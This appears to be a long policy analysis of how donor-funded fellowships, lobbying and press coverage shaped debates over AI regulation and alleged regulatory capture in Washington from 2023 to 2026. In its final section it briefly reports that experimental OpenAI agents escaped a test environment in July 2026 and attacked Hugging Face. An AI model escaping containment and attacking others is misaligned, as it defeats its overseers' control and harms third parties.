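| Todd Young | Horizon, on biosecurity; AAAS, on AI | In May 2024, thought the government's existing steps were mostly appropriate |
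| Ted Lieu | None | Alarmed in 2023; unconvinced of the need for a law by May 2024 |
| Cory Booker | None | Unconvinced |

Seven months after the October article, the two most alarmed lawmakers in this table had no reported fellow, and the two with fellows wanted only modest regulation. Six people are far too few for a statistical test, and reporters picked them because they had something interesting to say. But if the fellows had strongly influenced their offices, one would expect the lawmakers with fellows to be at least somewhat more alarmed than those without.

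Lieu's case also shows that a lawmaker can take a danger seriously without supporting a particular remedy. The network's critics sometimes argued as though convincing a senator of the danger were enough to get a licensing law.

### The safety groups start to lobby

Bordelon next reported, in *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying* (23 February 2024), that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, were now lobbying Washington directly about the risk of human extinction from AI. Lobbyists have to register and report their spending, so this work was more visible to the public than the fellowships were.

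Schonauer (2024), in *Trending*, summarised the critics in Politico's report as saying that the campaign was a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The claim about competition is at least possible, for the reasons Raji had given about licensing. It is much harder to see how asking Congress for strict safety laws would head off regulation, unless the critics meant that it would distract from other laws, such as those on copyright.

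The Center for AI Policy does not look much like a front for rich companies. It spent $483,720 on lobbying between December 2023 and early 2025, all on its own staff, and Legis1, a website that follows lobbying, lists only three lobbyists for it. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later asked readers of an effective altruism forum for money, saying that traditional donors had turned the group down and that it would close within 30 days without more funding, which a rich company could easily have provided.

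*Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, by a critic of the technology industry, objected to the February article on other grounds. It claimed that supporters of rapid AI development outspent the sceptics by at least 200 to one and asked why Politico had gone after the smaller side. The ratio seems plausible for registered lobbying. Organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying that year, but that total covers every issue they lobbied on, so the share spent on AI is unknown. The comparison also leaves out think tanks and fellowships, on which Open Philanthropy had spent far more than either safety group spent on lobbyists. If all forms of influence are counted, 200 to one is probably much too high.

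### May 2024 and the claim of dominance

In May 2024 Bordelon's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules and get lawmakers to worry about China instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, said his side had outmanoeuvred the safety lobby, which had fewer ties in Washington and knew less about how the city worked.

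Padilla had every reason to boast, and the Center for AI Safety had some reason to present itself as the underdog, because its sister organisation lobbies for the other side. But Politico also found lawmakers who agreed that the mood had changed. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force, called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path". He said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers, among which he did not count "an army of evil robots". Todd Young said the more people learned about the models, the more comfortable they were with what the government had already done.

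IBM does not account for all of this. Obernolte had spent months talking to the company and its allies, but he had also signed the Science Committee's letter in December, so some of his doubts were at least five months old. Lieu may have changed his mind because of lobbyists, or because a year had passed without a disaster. Politico's evidence doesn't show that either the lobbyists or the fellows changed anyone's mind.

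Still, the May article is difficult to reconcile with the October 2023 headline. A network that had taken over Washington shouldn't have lost its advantage within seven months to people who found it inexperienced. Perhaps it did dominate for a while, when few others were paying attention, and the companies then caught up. The executive order partly supports this reading, but the 2023 lobbying figures suggest that the companies were already lobbying in Washington.

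Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyists working on AI-related issues in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before, and found that 85 percent of them represented corporate interests. The Chamber of Commerce had 81 and Microsoft had 60. All but 96 lobbied the Senate, where Horizon was paying at most four people in October 2023.

These totals exaggerate the companies' advantage. Public Citizen counted lobbyists once for each client. There were 2,136 individual lobbyists, including those working on self-driving cars and facial recognition, many of whom had probably never considered extinction risk. Public Citizen also campaigns against corporate influence and had co-hosted the civil rights briefing in September 2023. Fellows have better access than lobbyists because they work in the office every day and don't have to wait for a meeting.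 Even with generous allowances for all this, the corporate side was many times larger when Politico first wrote about the fellows.

Congress also relied on these lobbyists for expertise on AI in 2024, because think tanks, nonprofits and universities were struggling to keep up with the technology, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. If so, the think tanks that Politico had described as dominating the debate were not lawmakers' main source of AI expertise.

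The evidence better supports a narrower version of the October claim. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's network was unusually strong among the few people in Washington who worked on advanced AI full time, and it reached the White House through RAND. In Congress it was one of several groups competing for attention, and by the spring of 2024 it was losing on licensing, the policy its critics had feared most.

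The May article also complicates the charge of industry capture, because the industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported regulation, though Time magazine reported that in private meetings they tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules. IBM, Meta and Nvidia openly opposed strict rules. Nvidia's lobbyists were criticizing a proposal to build controls into chips, which came from the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Yet IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for AAAS's six Senate fellows the previous autumn, as had Open Philanthropy's main funders, through Horizon. Rounds and Heinrich therefore had AI fellows whose sponsors included both sides of the fight over regulation.

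The number of lobbyists kept growing. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, a later count of individuals, found 2,210 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024, almost a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

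## 2025 and 2026: new reporting on the fellows, and what Congress did about its staffing

On 6 November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published an investigation of Horizon by Robert Schmad. Republicans now controlled both houses of Congress and the White House, and Schmad focused on chip export controls rather than licences. Many effective altruists support these controls because they worry about China's military uses of AI and its lack of safeguards on research.

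Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. That is a running total, whereas Politico's figure of six in October 2023 was close to a head count on a single day, so neither shows how many fellows were in Congress in autumn 2025. An advertisement for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* on an effective altruism website that summer mentioned more than 85 fellows and alumni, so on the Examiner's count fewer than one in five had gone to Congress.

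The programme that Dustin Moskovitz's money launched has sent more fellows to Republicans than to Democrats. This counts against the suspicion that it is a Democratic operation, although Moskovitz pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump. It does not rebut the charge of donor capture, because a donor who wants a policy to outlast elections needs support in both parties.

Some of Schmad's best evidence came from Horizon's own published profiles of two fellows. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, and studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both later received offers to stay in government.

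In 2023, Politico relied largely on a recruitment page that listed what Horizon's fellows might do. These profiles describe work that two fellows did, but only one of them was in Congress, and export controls are part of that committee's ordinary business. "Supporting export controls" could mean arguing for tighter rules or preparing briefings for members who had already made up their minds.

### Jim Banks and Nvidia

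Schmad's most prominent example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, Banks's staff and Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters about Nvidia's relationship with China, especially its alleged role in exploiting gaps in the export rules. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign businesses in buying the most advanced chips. Senators then added the bill to their version of the annual defence act.

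The fellow was in the office when the staff drafted the letters. But Schmad did not report when the fellowship ended, so the fellow may have left before anyone drafted the bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow helped shape it.

The fellow probably worked on the letters, because a technology specialist is the obvious person to ask about chip exports. But Warren's office also worked on them, and Schmad did not report a Horizon fellow there. Warren's staff apparently wanted to press Nvidia without Horizon's help.

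Republicans who care most about national security want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military whether or not they know about effective altruism, so Banks might well have proposed the same bill with no fellow in his office. A fellow could still have influenced the details, such as which chips the bill covered. Finding out would require earlier drafts of the bill or an answer from Banks.

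Horizon told the Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organisations entirely direct the fellows' work. If so, Banks is responsible for what the fellow did, as he is under the Senate's rules. But Horizon's reply doesn't address how donors can benefit. A donor who favours export controls can benefit even if Banks gives every instruction, because the fellowship gives Banks more staff time for a policy they both want.

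Schmad also quoted an anonymous source close to the institute, who had socialised with fellows and said they held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The source was probably friendly to Horizon and was relying on informal impressions. The Examiner also had firmer evidence, since some fellows had published essays that criticised the apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposed overly burdensome regulation. These public essays are good evidence against the idea that Horizon takes only believers, though they don't show what the fellow in Banks's office thought.

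### From licences to chips

Schmad reused Tim Stretton's 2023 complaint that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", but it fits the new case badly. Critics had said that licensing would help the leading AI companies by keeping out rivals, whereas export controls cost Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, sales in China. Nvidia had also helped to pay for the AAAS cohort in 2023. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said the company's view of the rules on chip sales was "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy".

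Anyone who alleges industry capture over chips therefore has to say which companies were responsible. The most plausible version is that AI developers gained at Nvidia's expense. Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 asking it to keep the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The company cited national security, but it would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The GAIN AI Act could also help American developers by moving them up the queue for chips. Sam Altman has argued that American firms are not short of high-end chips, and if he is right, moving up the queue would help them little.

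The foundation's network and Anthropic did not clearly agree on licensing, since Jack Clark had argued against it. They did agree on chips, which makes the suspicion of industry capture a little stronger than it was in 2023. Moskovitz weakened it somewhat in 2025 by transferring his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He gave up the personal profit, but the charity now gains if Anthropic does well. If the same charity also pays for fellowships, the fellows' sponsor has a direct interest in an AI company.

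Donor capture better describes what critics fear here. A donor who worries about catastrophe would want to keep the most powerful chips from a country he thinks has weak safeguards.

Many people besides the fellows want stricter controls on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of both parties were pushing that month to include them in the year's defence bill. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, said Congress might restrict chip exports before the session ended. With support this broad, it is hard to argue that lawmakers wanted controls because of a handful of fellows. It is easier to believe that the fellowships helped senators who already wanted them.

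The Senate's restriction on work that touches a funder's interests is also harder to apply to work on chips. Donor-advised funds supplied most of Horizon's 2024 income. One of the donors behind them could own shares in Nvidia or a competitor, and the supervising senator could not learn this from the public filings. Horizon could tell the senator privately, but the public would not know.

### Ben Buchanan's White House post

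The Examiner's April 2026 article covered the executive branch under President Biden. The paper obtained documents under the Freedom of Information Act showing how Jason Matheny, who held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan to work on AI policy. Buchanan directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan later helped design the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports to China.

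Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. The public therefore paid for his work, whereas a Senate office gets a Horizon fellow for free. The two arrangements also differed in their legal basis. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act plainly covers the White House's use of a university employee, although Schmad had written in November, as Politico had in 2023, that it also covers fellows in Congress.

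Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule in the post and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Buchanan's influence on policy is much better established than that of any Horizon fellow in Congress. Semafor had called him "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports. His role makes the case important, but it is weak evidence of the conflict of interest the Examiner suggested. Anthropic's letter in favour of the controls came in 2025, years after Buchanan entered the White House, so it can't show that he was following the company's wishes. The article conceded that donors often choose to support people who already agree with them. On that view, Open Philanthropy did not need to change Buchanan's mind, but its money still made people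 with his outlook easier for the White House to find.

Schmad's November article also reported that Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". He was speaking to his own staff and may have wanted to encourage them. But as with Biden's executive order, the clearest claim of influence over the controls is about a think tank and the executive branch.

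### Horizon after the criticism

Horizon kept growing. About three years after its launch, it said in a job advertisement on Mediabistro that the fellowship had helped more than 100 experts into roles at think tanks, in Congress and in federal agencies. It also claimed that its events, career advice and headhunting had supported over 1,000 people and led to "many dozens" of job moves.

In 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service added an accelerator, a shorter programme for people who want to enter the field. Two pilot groups had more than 60 participants in total, and the institute committed about $400,000 to career grants. It planned to expand to 100 to 150 or more participants and give out over $1 million each year.

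The Senate requires a report when someone else pays a fellow. No such report exists for a person who gets a career grant or help from a headhunter and then takes an ordinary Senate job, because the Senate pays the salary. A staffer on a public salary is less worrying, but as this kind of help grows, the fellowship figures will reflect less and less of Horizon's effect on who works in Washington.

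Horizon's call for its 2027 class shows that the terms of the fellowship have also improved. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reprinted the call in 2026.

| | Late 2023 | 2027 class |
|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow, base salary | $70,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow, base salary | $105,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow, base salary | No such level | $190,000 or more |
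| Additional money | Health insurance stipend | $17,000 for benefits, $3,000 for professional development, up to $3,000 for moving |

Senior fellows usually need at least 12 years of full-time experience, and Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. That role differs from the picture of a young specialist helping an overworked aide. It could also lead to more disclosure, since a senior fellow in a Senate office would very likely earn enough to have to report personal finances. Junior fellows can now go only to think tanks.

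The basic arrangement that Politico described has not changed, but Horizon's call for applicants has. It now asks for expertise in a technology and a wish to work on hard policy problems, and no longer mentions the long-term risks that featured in the first recruitment pages. Horizon had dropped some of the older language before Politico's article appeared, so the criticism can't explain the whole change. The effective altruism movement still treats the fellowship as a good route for its members, since one effective altruism website lists it under AI safety, but university careers offices advertise it too.

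Horizon says over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time work in policy or government. Earlier, when few fellows had finished, Founders Pledge reported that 100 percent had stayed in policy and public service. Both figures are far higher than the two-thirds that TechCongress reports for public service and nonprofits. But Horizon's figure doesn't measure how many specialists Congress has kept, because it covers all policy and government work, presumably including think tanks. Several think tanks that work on AI depend on grants from the same foundation that launched Horizon.

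Less information is available about Horizon's funding. The filings that Grantable compiles run only to 2024, so they can't show how much of Horizon's current budget comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Horizon told the Examiner about its "many donors" but gave no names or amounts.

### Other people's fellows

The older programmes also continued. Wood (2025) reported that AAAS chose six AI fellows to serve in Congress in 2025–26 from more than 230 candidates, compared with 130 applicants for the first six places in 2023. One of the 2025–26 fellows was an engineering professor from the University of Texas at San Antonio whose subjects were AI and health. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists for 2026 and includes export controls among the subjects they would advise on.

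Mike Rounds, whose office had both a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow in 2023, took another outside-funded technologist in January 2025. The new fellow, from TechCongress, was a data scientist who had used machine learning to analyse public opinion. TechCongress is reluctant to send fellows to the same office two years running, but an office can still move between programmes, and one that did so every year would never need to hire its own specialist.

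Some groups on the right now train existing congressional staff. In 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* described the Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which is for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. Hammond said technical talent was scarce "especially on the right". Aides were coming to him because their bosses wanted to do something on AI but had given them no further direction.

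Unlike Horizon's fellowship, the foundation's trains people who already have government jobs, so it doesn't supply offices with free labour and the Senate's rules on outside pay aren't the main issue. It can still influence what they think. The same is true of the R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, a six-week course for congressional policy staff that ran for a second time in 2026. R Street, a free-market think tank, openly promises a "market-oriented lens", so aides who sign up know roughly what to expect.

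These conservative programmes are only partly rivals to Horizon. The Foundation for American Innovation has hosted Horizon fellows and co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, a programme for more senior policymakers that Horizon's job advertisement lists among its own recent launches. The network is meant to make policymakers less dependent on company briefings, but it includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, along with dinners and expert sessions.

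### What Congress did for itself

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that he saw private technology fellowships as broadly positive, but asked why Congress relied on the private sector for brain power "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Travis Moore of TechCongress similarly told Roll Call in February 2026 that expertise "needs to live in-house". The need for expertise was growing, and in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law on frontier AI models that was nearly 270 pages long.

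Congress had done a little about its staffing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar called the team "better than nothing", though not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment. In July 2026 the House launched a program in which experts from its new AI Center help staff build software for congressional operations, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026). The program may save aides a lot of time, but senators can't use it to find out whether an export rule would work. The AI Talent Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025) announced in December 2025, would make it easier to hire AI experts for federal agencies,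 not for congressional offices.

The most ambitious proposal was a bill to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced it in late October 2026 with three other Democrats and Obernolte. The office would report on important trends in science and technology and answer questions from Congress within two weeks. The quick answers would help with a common problem with official studies, which can arrive after the vote.

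The bill did not specify any funding, and similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses. Supporters had most recently asked for $6 million. The original office was spending $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves thought a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. Horizon spent slightly less than $6 million in 2024. At the rates for the 2027 class, $6 million would cover the pay and regular stipends of about 40 ordinary Horizon fellows, with nothing left for managers or an office.

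The new body might not end the reliance on outsiders either. Will reported that its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. If their employers kept paying them, Congress would face the same questions about funders' interests as it does with fellows. The one-year limit would also cause the same turnover that Kosar complains about. A congressional office could at least publish everyone's employer and keep people away from subjects in which that employer has a stake.

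On 20 October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced that he was recruiting an AI fellow to join his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no other House member who had directly recruited an aide to work only on AI, though she expected some to follow. Moran told her that in other offices the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects.

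Moran had already introduced a bill that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and he was co-sponsoring three bills on export controls. His committees don't give him much technical help. Committee staff supply most of the House's AI expertise, and the majority party hires most of those staff, so his party lost that advantage when Democrats won the House in November.

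It is not clear who will pay the new fellow. Moran's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the job a "paid position" in his Washington office, and Irwin describes it as a direct hire to Moran's personal staff. Both descriptions suggest that the money will come from the ordinary allowance House members use to pay their aides, but neither identifies the payer, and the House also uses "fellow" for someone whose salary comes from outside. Moran should know the two meanings, since he sits on the House Ethics Committee, which issues the guidance on outside-paid fellows. If the House is paying, the fellow's name and salary will appear in its quarterly spending reports in 2027.

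## How the charge of capture spread in the press and in politics, 2023 to 2026

Other outlets soon published much shorter accounts of Politico's October 2023 article. These mentioned the senators, the fellows and the billionaire but left out most of the replies and qualifications.

Four days after the article appeared, Lazzaro (2023) correctly reported in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy funded the fellows. But she also described "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". She discussed the story alongside the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, which freed companies to spend without limit on elections, and the nearly $69 million that five big technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. A reader could easily conclude that those companies were paying the fellows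 too.

Lazzaro's word "covertly" had some basis in the Politico article. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had told Politico that "it's all kind of hidden", and David Skaggs suspected an attempt to mask the funders. Politico attributed these opinions to the two men, but Lazzaro presented the secrecy as something the article had revealed. She also left out every reply, including a statement from Martin Heinrich's office that his fellow always worked under senior aides.

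The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire linked to the conservative Daily Caller, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing", a label Politico had not used. It added that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. This was relevant information about the donors, but two of the four senators it listed with Horizon fellows were Republicans. Politico had described the fellows as "closely tied" to a network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, whereas the newswire said the fellows themselves were working to shift policy in that direction. It kept Open Philanthropy's statement that it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, but dropped the offices' answers and the whole dispute about licensing.

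The New American changed the story the most. It blamed "deep-pocketed companies" for stoking fear to get policy "favorable to their bottom line", although the money came from a foundation. Deborah Raji had worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy might entrench the leading companies by pushing for licences. The magazine reported her as contending that the foundation wanted licences in order to entrench those companies. It also reported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion.

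| | Who is behind the fellows | What the fellows do | Replies included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | A foundation backed by billionaires and tied to AI firms | Take part in negotiations over AI rules | Horizon, the foundation and most of the offices |
| Fortune newsletter | The same foundation, then "Silicon Valley forces" | Directly influence AI policy | None |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | A "left-wing" foundation | Work to shift policy towards existential risk | The foundation's |
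| The New American | Companies seeking profit, through a foundation | Hold "strategically placed" jobs | The foundation's |

### Critics who wanted opposite things

Raji wanted Congress to regulate the AI systems already in use. Politico listed her concerns as bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and weaker privacy. The New American repeated the list but left out bias. It then concluded that the foundation was following an "authoritarian playbook" by using fear to justify more government control, although Raji was also asking for government control, over different things.

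Both sides could use the story because it contained two complaints. The first, which almost anyone can support, was that a rich donor had too much say. The second was that this donor's priorities were crowding out better ones, though critics disagreed completely about what those were.

The charge of capture worked better for people who wanted fewer rules. In March 2026 the Trump administration published a framework for AI legislation with seven priorities. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, pointed out that it left out algorithmic bias and covered data privacy only for children. It did include copyright. One of the framework's main architects was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the best-known person accusing AI safety advocates of capture. In December 2025 he had dismissed state laws against algorithmic discrimination as "ideological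 meddling". Raji and Venkatasubramanian are not responsible for how Sacks used an argument like theirs, but his use of it did little to help their cause.

The language had also become harsher by then. Politico's December 2023 article on effective altruism (copied on another site as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*) quoted an anonymous researcher describing "an epic infiltration". The article also reported that Open Philanthropy had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into think tanks and programmes that place staffers in Congress. Most of the money Politico had itemised in October went to the think tanks.

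In March 2024 the charge of infiltration, previously made in an anonymous quotation, appeared in a Daily Beast headline, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. The article described "new age ideologues" who believed that AI would become conscious and wipe out humanity, although the usual arguments about catastrophe don't require a conscious machine. It was prompted by a report that the State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI, which compared the threat from AI to nuclear weapons. The charge now apparently extended to Gladstone's Mark Beall, who had himself made fun of effective altruists two months earlier, telling VentureBeat that they had "stumbled into" Washington.

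### David Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made his most famous accusation. In a reply on X to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

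Sacks used "regulatory capture" to mean industry capture, and his reasoning resembles Raji's. But he was accusing a company of influencing state legislatures, and he did not mention congressional fellows. Politico's reporting did not support his accusation, since a Horizon fellow in the Senate has no role in writing a California bill. Clark was also an awkward target because he had publicly opposed licensing in 2023.

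Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei had also rejected the accusation and that Reid Hoffman, who first funded TechCongress, was defending the company.

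Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to Politico figures cited by Gizmodo. This is good evidence that it was trying to influence policy through ordinary lobbying. To show capture, Sacks would have needed to identify a rule that Anthropic obtained and that helped it at the expense of smaller companies.

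His next accusation, in November 2025, was closer to the original story. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had supposedly built with $1 billion. His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a pause in its development. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt traced much of the groups' money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest.

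The concentration of funding is a reasonable concern, and Weiss-Blatt's map is more serious evidence than anything Sacks had offered in October. But a list of grants doesn't show that the grants changed public opinion. To argue that they did, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's spending, so a better comparison would be with other democracies where these donors have spent little.

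Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people's main worries were cheating, bias and lost jobs, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the donors had manufactured the public's distrust, more of it would probably concern the risks they talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern. This answers the suggestion of bad faith, but not Weiss-Blatt's complaint that a movement with so few funders is "a top down one".

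Sacks turned to the Biden administration in March 2026, when an old video was circulating in which the investor Marc Andreessen called its plans to centralise AI "absolutely horrifying". Sacks agreed, and said that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone on to work at Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group, reported that the post had nearly 60 million views.

Sacks had singled out Anthropic, which had in fact hired two of Biden's AI officials, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and taken on Ben Buchanan as an adviser. But the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. The largest number, 22, went to OpenAI.

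His post was about people who worked for a president, so the reporting on congressional fellows doesn't support this accusation either. A job taken after leaving government is also weak evidence of what someone believed while in it. It could be a sign that an official favoured a future employer, which would be worth investigating, but the same concern applies at least as much to the people who went to OpenAI.

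Sacks had a conflict of interest of his own. He served as a special government employee, and the ethics office made his venture firm sell only some of its AI holdings. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but not what they found. He gave up the adviser's post in March 2026 to co-chair a White House technology council. In May he persuaded Trump, in a last-minute call, to scrap an executive order that would have required a long government review of AI models. Nobody has documented anything comparable for a Horizon fellow.

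### The Bull Moose Project's billions

In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, the largest version of the accusation so far. It claims that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. It also claims that they have made more than $611 million in political donations, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats.

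Unlike Sacks's posts, this report uses the story of the fellows. Its summary claims that programmes funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices and at the departments of defence, homeland security and state. These places closely match those in Politico's 2023 article. The report added the description "EA-aligned", since Politico never established what most of the fellows believed.

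About 86 percent of the headline figure is money that has been pledged but not spent. The group expects tens of billions to come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The amount will depend on the value of Anthropic's shares when they sell, and the founders could give it to unrelated causes such as hospitals.

The $5.9 billion covers six years of political donations, grants and lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Coefficient Giving's grants account for $3.9 billion of it, or about two-thirds. The foundation has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to The Next Web, and a good deal of that has gone to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Weiss-Blatt, who is unlikely to have understated the network's funding, found that all its main donors together gave a little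 over $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI. Unless she missed most of it, the bulk of the $3.9 billion had nothing to do with AI policy. The roughly $15 million known to have gone to Horizon and its first class of fellows is about 0.25 percent of the $5.9 billion.

The report's summary also gives no way to tell which donations in the $611 million political total had anything to do with AI. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million of that total, and the other big funders include Hoffman, Bankman-Fried and Reed Hastings of Netflix, but wealthy Democrats give to Democrats for many reasons.

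The group's own texts are also inconsistent. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, claims that all of the roughly $6 billion went to support "Democrats and left-wing causes", but the report puts political giving at about a tenth of that. The press release also applies the figure of 99.8 percent to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, while the summary applies it to the whole group of donors. Both could be true by coincidence, but more likely somebody at Bull Moose mixed up the two groups.

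The New York Post then used the figures to argue that "doomers have been spending a fortune". It said the $611 million had gone to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations, which blurs what the report had called political giving. The passage with the totals did not mention congressional fellows. It followed a quotation from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer did not cite the figures there, but the Post presented them as support for his claim.

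The Canadian blog Pixel Envy, which quoted these passages, objected that the Post had not told readers who funded Leamer's group. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) had identified the group months earlier as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC's donors include Andreessen's venture capital firm and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The objection is hard to answer, because the Post was warning readers about hidden money while quoting a spokesman for a group funded by the other side.

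Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* is less conclusive about Bull Moose itself. The group shares an address and has financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump gave the institute $1 million, and his former chief of staff oversees it. These links place Bull Moose firmly in Trump's camp, but they don't show that AI companies paid for its report, and the group has attacked Google over its antitrust trial. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Bull Moose does not have to disclose its donors, so readers of its report know less about who paid for it than Politico's readers knew about who paid for Horizon.

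### September 2026

The charge of capture reached its largest audience after two events in the summer of 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that his post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

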